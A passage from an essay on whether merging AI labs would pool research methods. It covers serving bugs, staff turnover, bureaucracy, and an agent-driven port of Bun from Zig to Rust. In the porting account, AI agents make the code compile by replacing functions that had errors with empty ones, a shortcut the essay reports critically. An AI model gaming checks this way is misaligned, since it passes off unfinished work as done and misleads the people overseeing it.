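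Running the same model on several kinds of chip also creates errors that are hard to find. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explained that bugs in the software serving Claude had made some of its answers worse for several weeks. One bug, caused by a fault in the compiler for Google's TPUs, sometimes made the system drop the most likely next word. Anthropic's tests missed the decline that users were complaining about. These bugs affected finished models, but a similar fault in training would be worse, because it could make a good method look useless.

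Staff may also leave before their knowledge has spread. In one week of June 2026 Google lost Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Employees gave Nolan reasons including burnout, frustration at being behind, a dispute over defence contracts and the chance to own shares in a company about to go public. All of these can arise without a merger, but a merged programme would also take away employees' chance of getting rich at a start-up, and some would object to working for a government.

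Bureaucracy, one of the doubts that Forethought's Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson raise about a single project, is harder to measure. The concern is worth taking seriously even if the merged programme is no worse run than the average lab, because when several labs compete, the best-run one sets the pace. Suppose that differences in management make research about 20% faster or slower from one lab to the next. The best of five labs would then be about 23% faster than the average one. A merged programme run only as well as the average lab would improve its methods about 2.4x a year instead of 3x, which would cancel a pooling gain of 1.5x in two years.

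Hadshar and Davidson also argue that competition could raise innovation enough to outweigh the money wasted on duplicated work. They accept that rising costs will reduce the number of projects but see no reason for it to fall to one. For example, if the income from advanced AI is more than double the cost of training it, two developers can split the income and both make a profit.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a design that would keep some of the competition. A central project could do only pre-training and safety testing, then share models slightly behind its best with many companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would pool pre-training methods, which Betker's compute multipliers measure best, and leave rivals to make separate attempts at reinforcement learning. Hadshar and Davidson propose the design to limit the project's power, though, and don't discuss pooling methods. Their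 objections apply to pooled methods as much as to pooled chips, and their objection about innovation applies somewhat more to methods, since a merger can reduce the supply of new ideas but not the number of chips it already has.

### Whether AI agents would do the joining

The work needed to combine code may be falling quickly. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a widely used tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to rewrite it. With AI agents, he did it in 11 days for about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

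He first spent three hours working with Claude, Anthropic's model, on a guide to translating each pattern in the old code. He tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a fourth corrected them. Up to 64 copies worked at once. The copies then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and worked through the failing tests until Bun passed all of them on six platforms.

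Sumner has an interest in the result, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model. But Anthropic has used the new version in Claude Code since June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of that program. If agents can do the same for training software, a merged programme could move a partner's optimiser or data pipeline to its own system in weeks, for a tiny fraction of the cost of a training run.

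Much of this speed came from conditions that a merger would lack. Bun had a test suite with more than a million checks that didn't depend on the programming language, so the agents could find out whether a change had broken something. Nobody has an equivalent for a training recipe. A mistake may only make the model slightly worse, and finding it may take a large training run. Even with those tests, the new version of Bun had 19 known faults. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the finished program was missing a line it needed because the line was inside a kind of check that Rust removes and Zig keeps.

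Moving one method from one kind of chip to another is closer to what Sumner did. Engineers can give the old and new code the same weights and text and compare the results at every step. The results would not match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently. The engineers would have to decide how much difference to tolerate, and they could still miss a fault like the one in the TPU compiler.

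Sumner also knew the program thoroughly because he had written the first version, and he spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting their instructions. At one point the agents made the code compile by replacing the functions that had errors with empty ones. After a merger, few people would know both labs' systems well enough to notice such shortcuts.

Above all, he wanted the new program to behave exactly like the old one. Labs that merge have to choose between two data filters or two reinforcement-learning recipes, and even if agents copied both perfectly, the labs would not know which combination trains the better model. The programme would still have to train models to find out, and faster porting would not reduce the chips or time those runs need.
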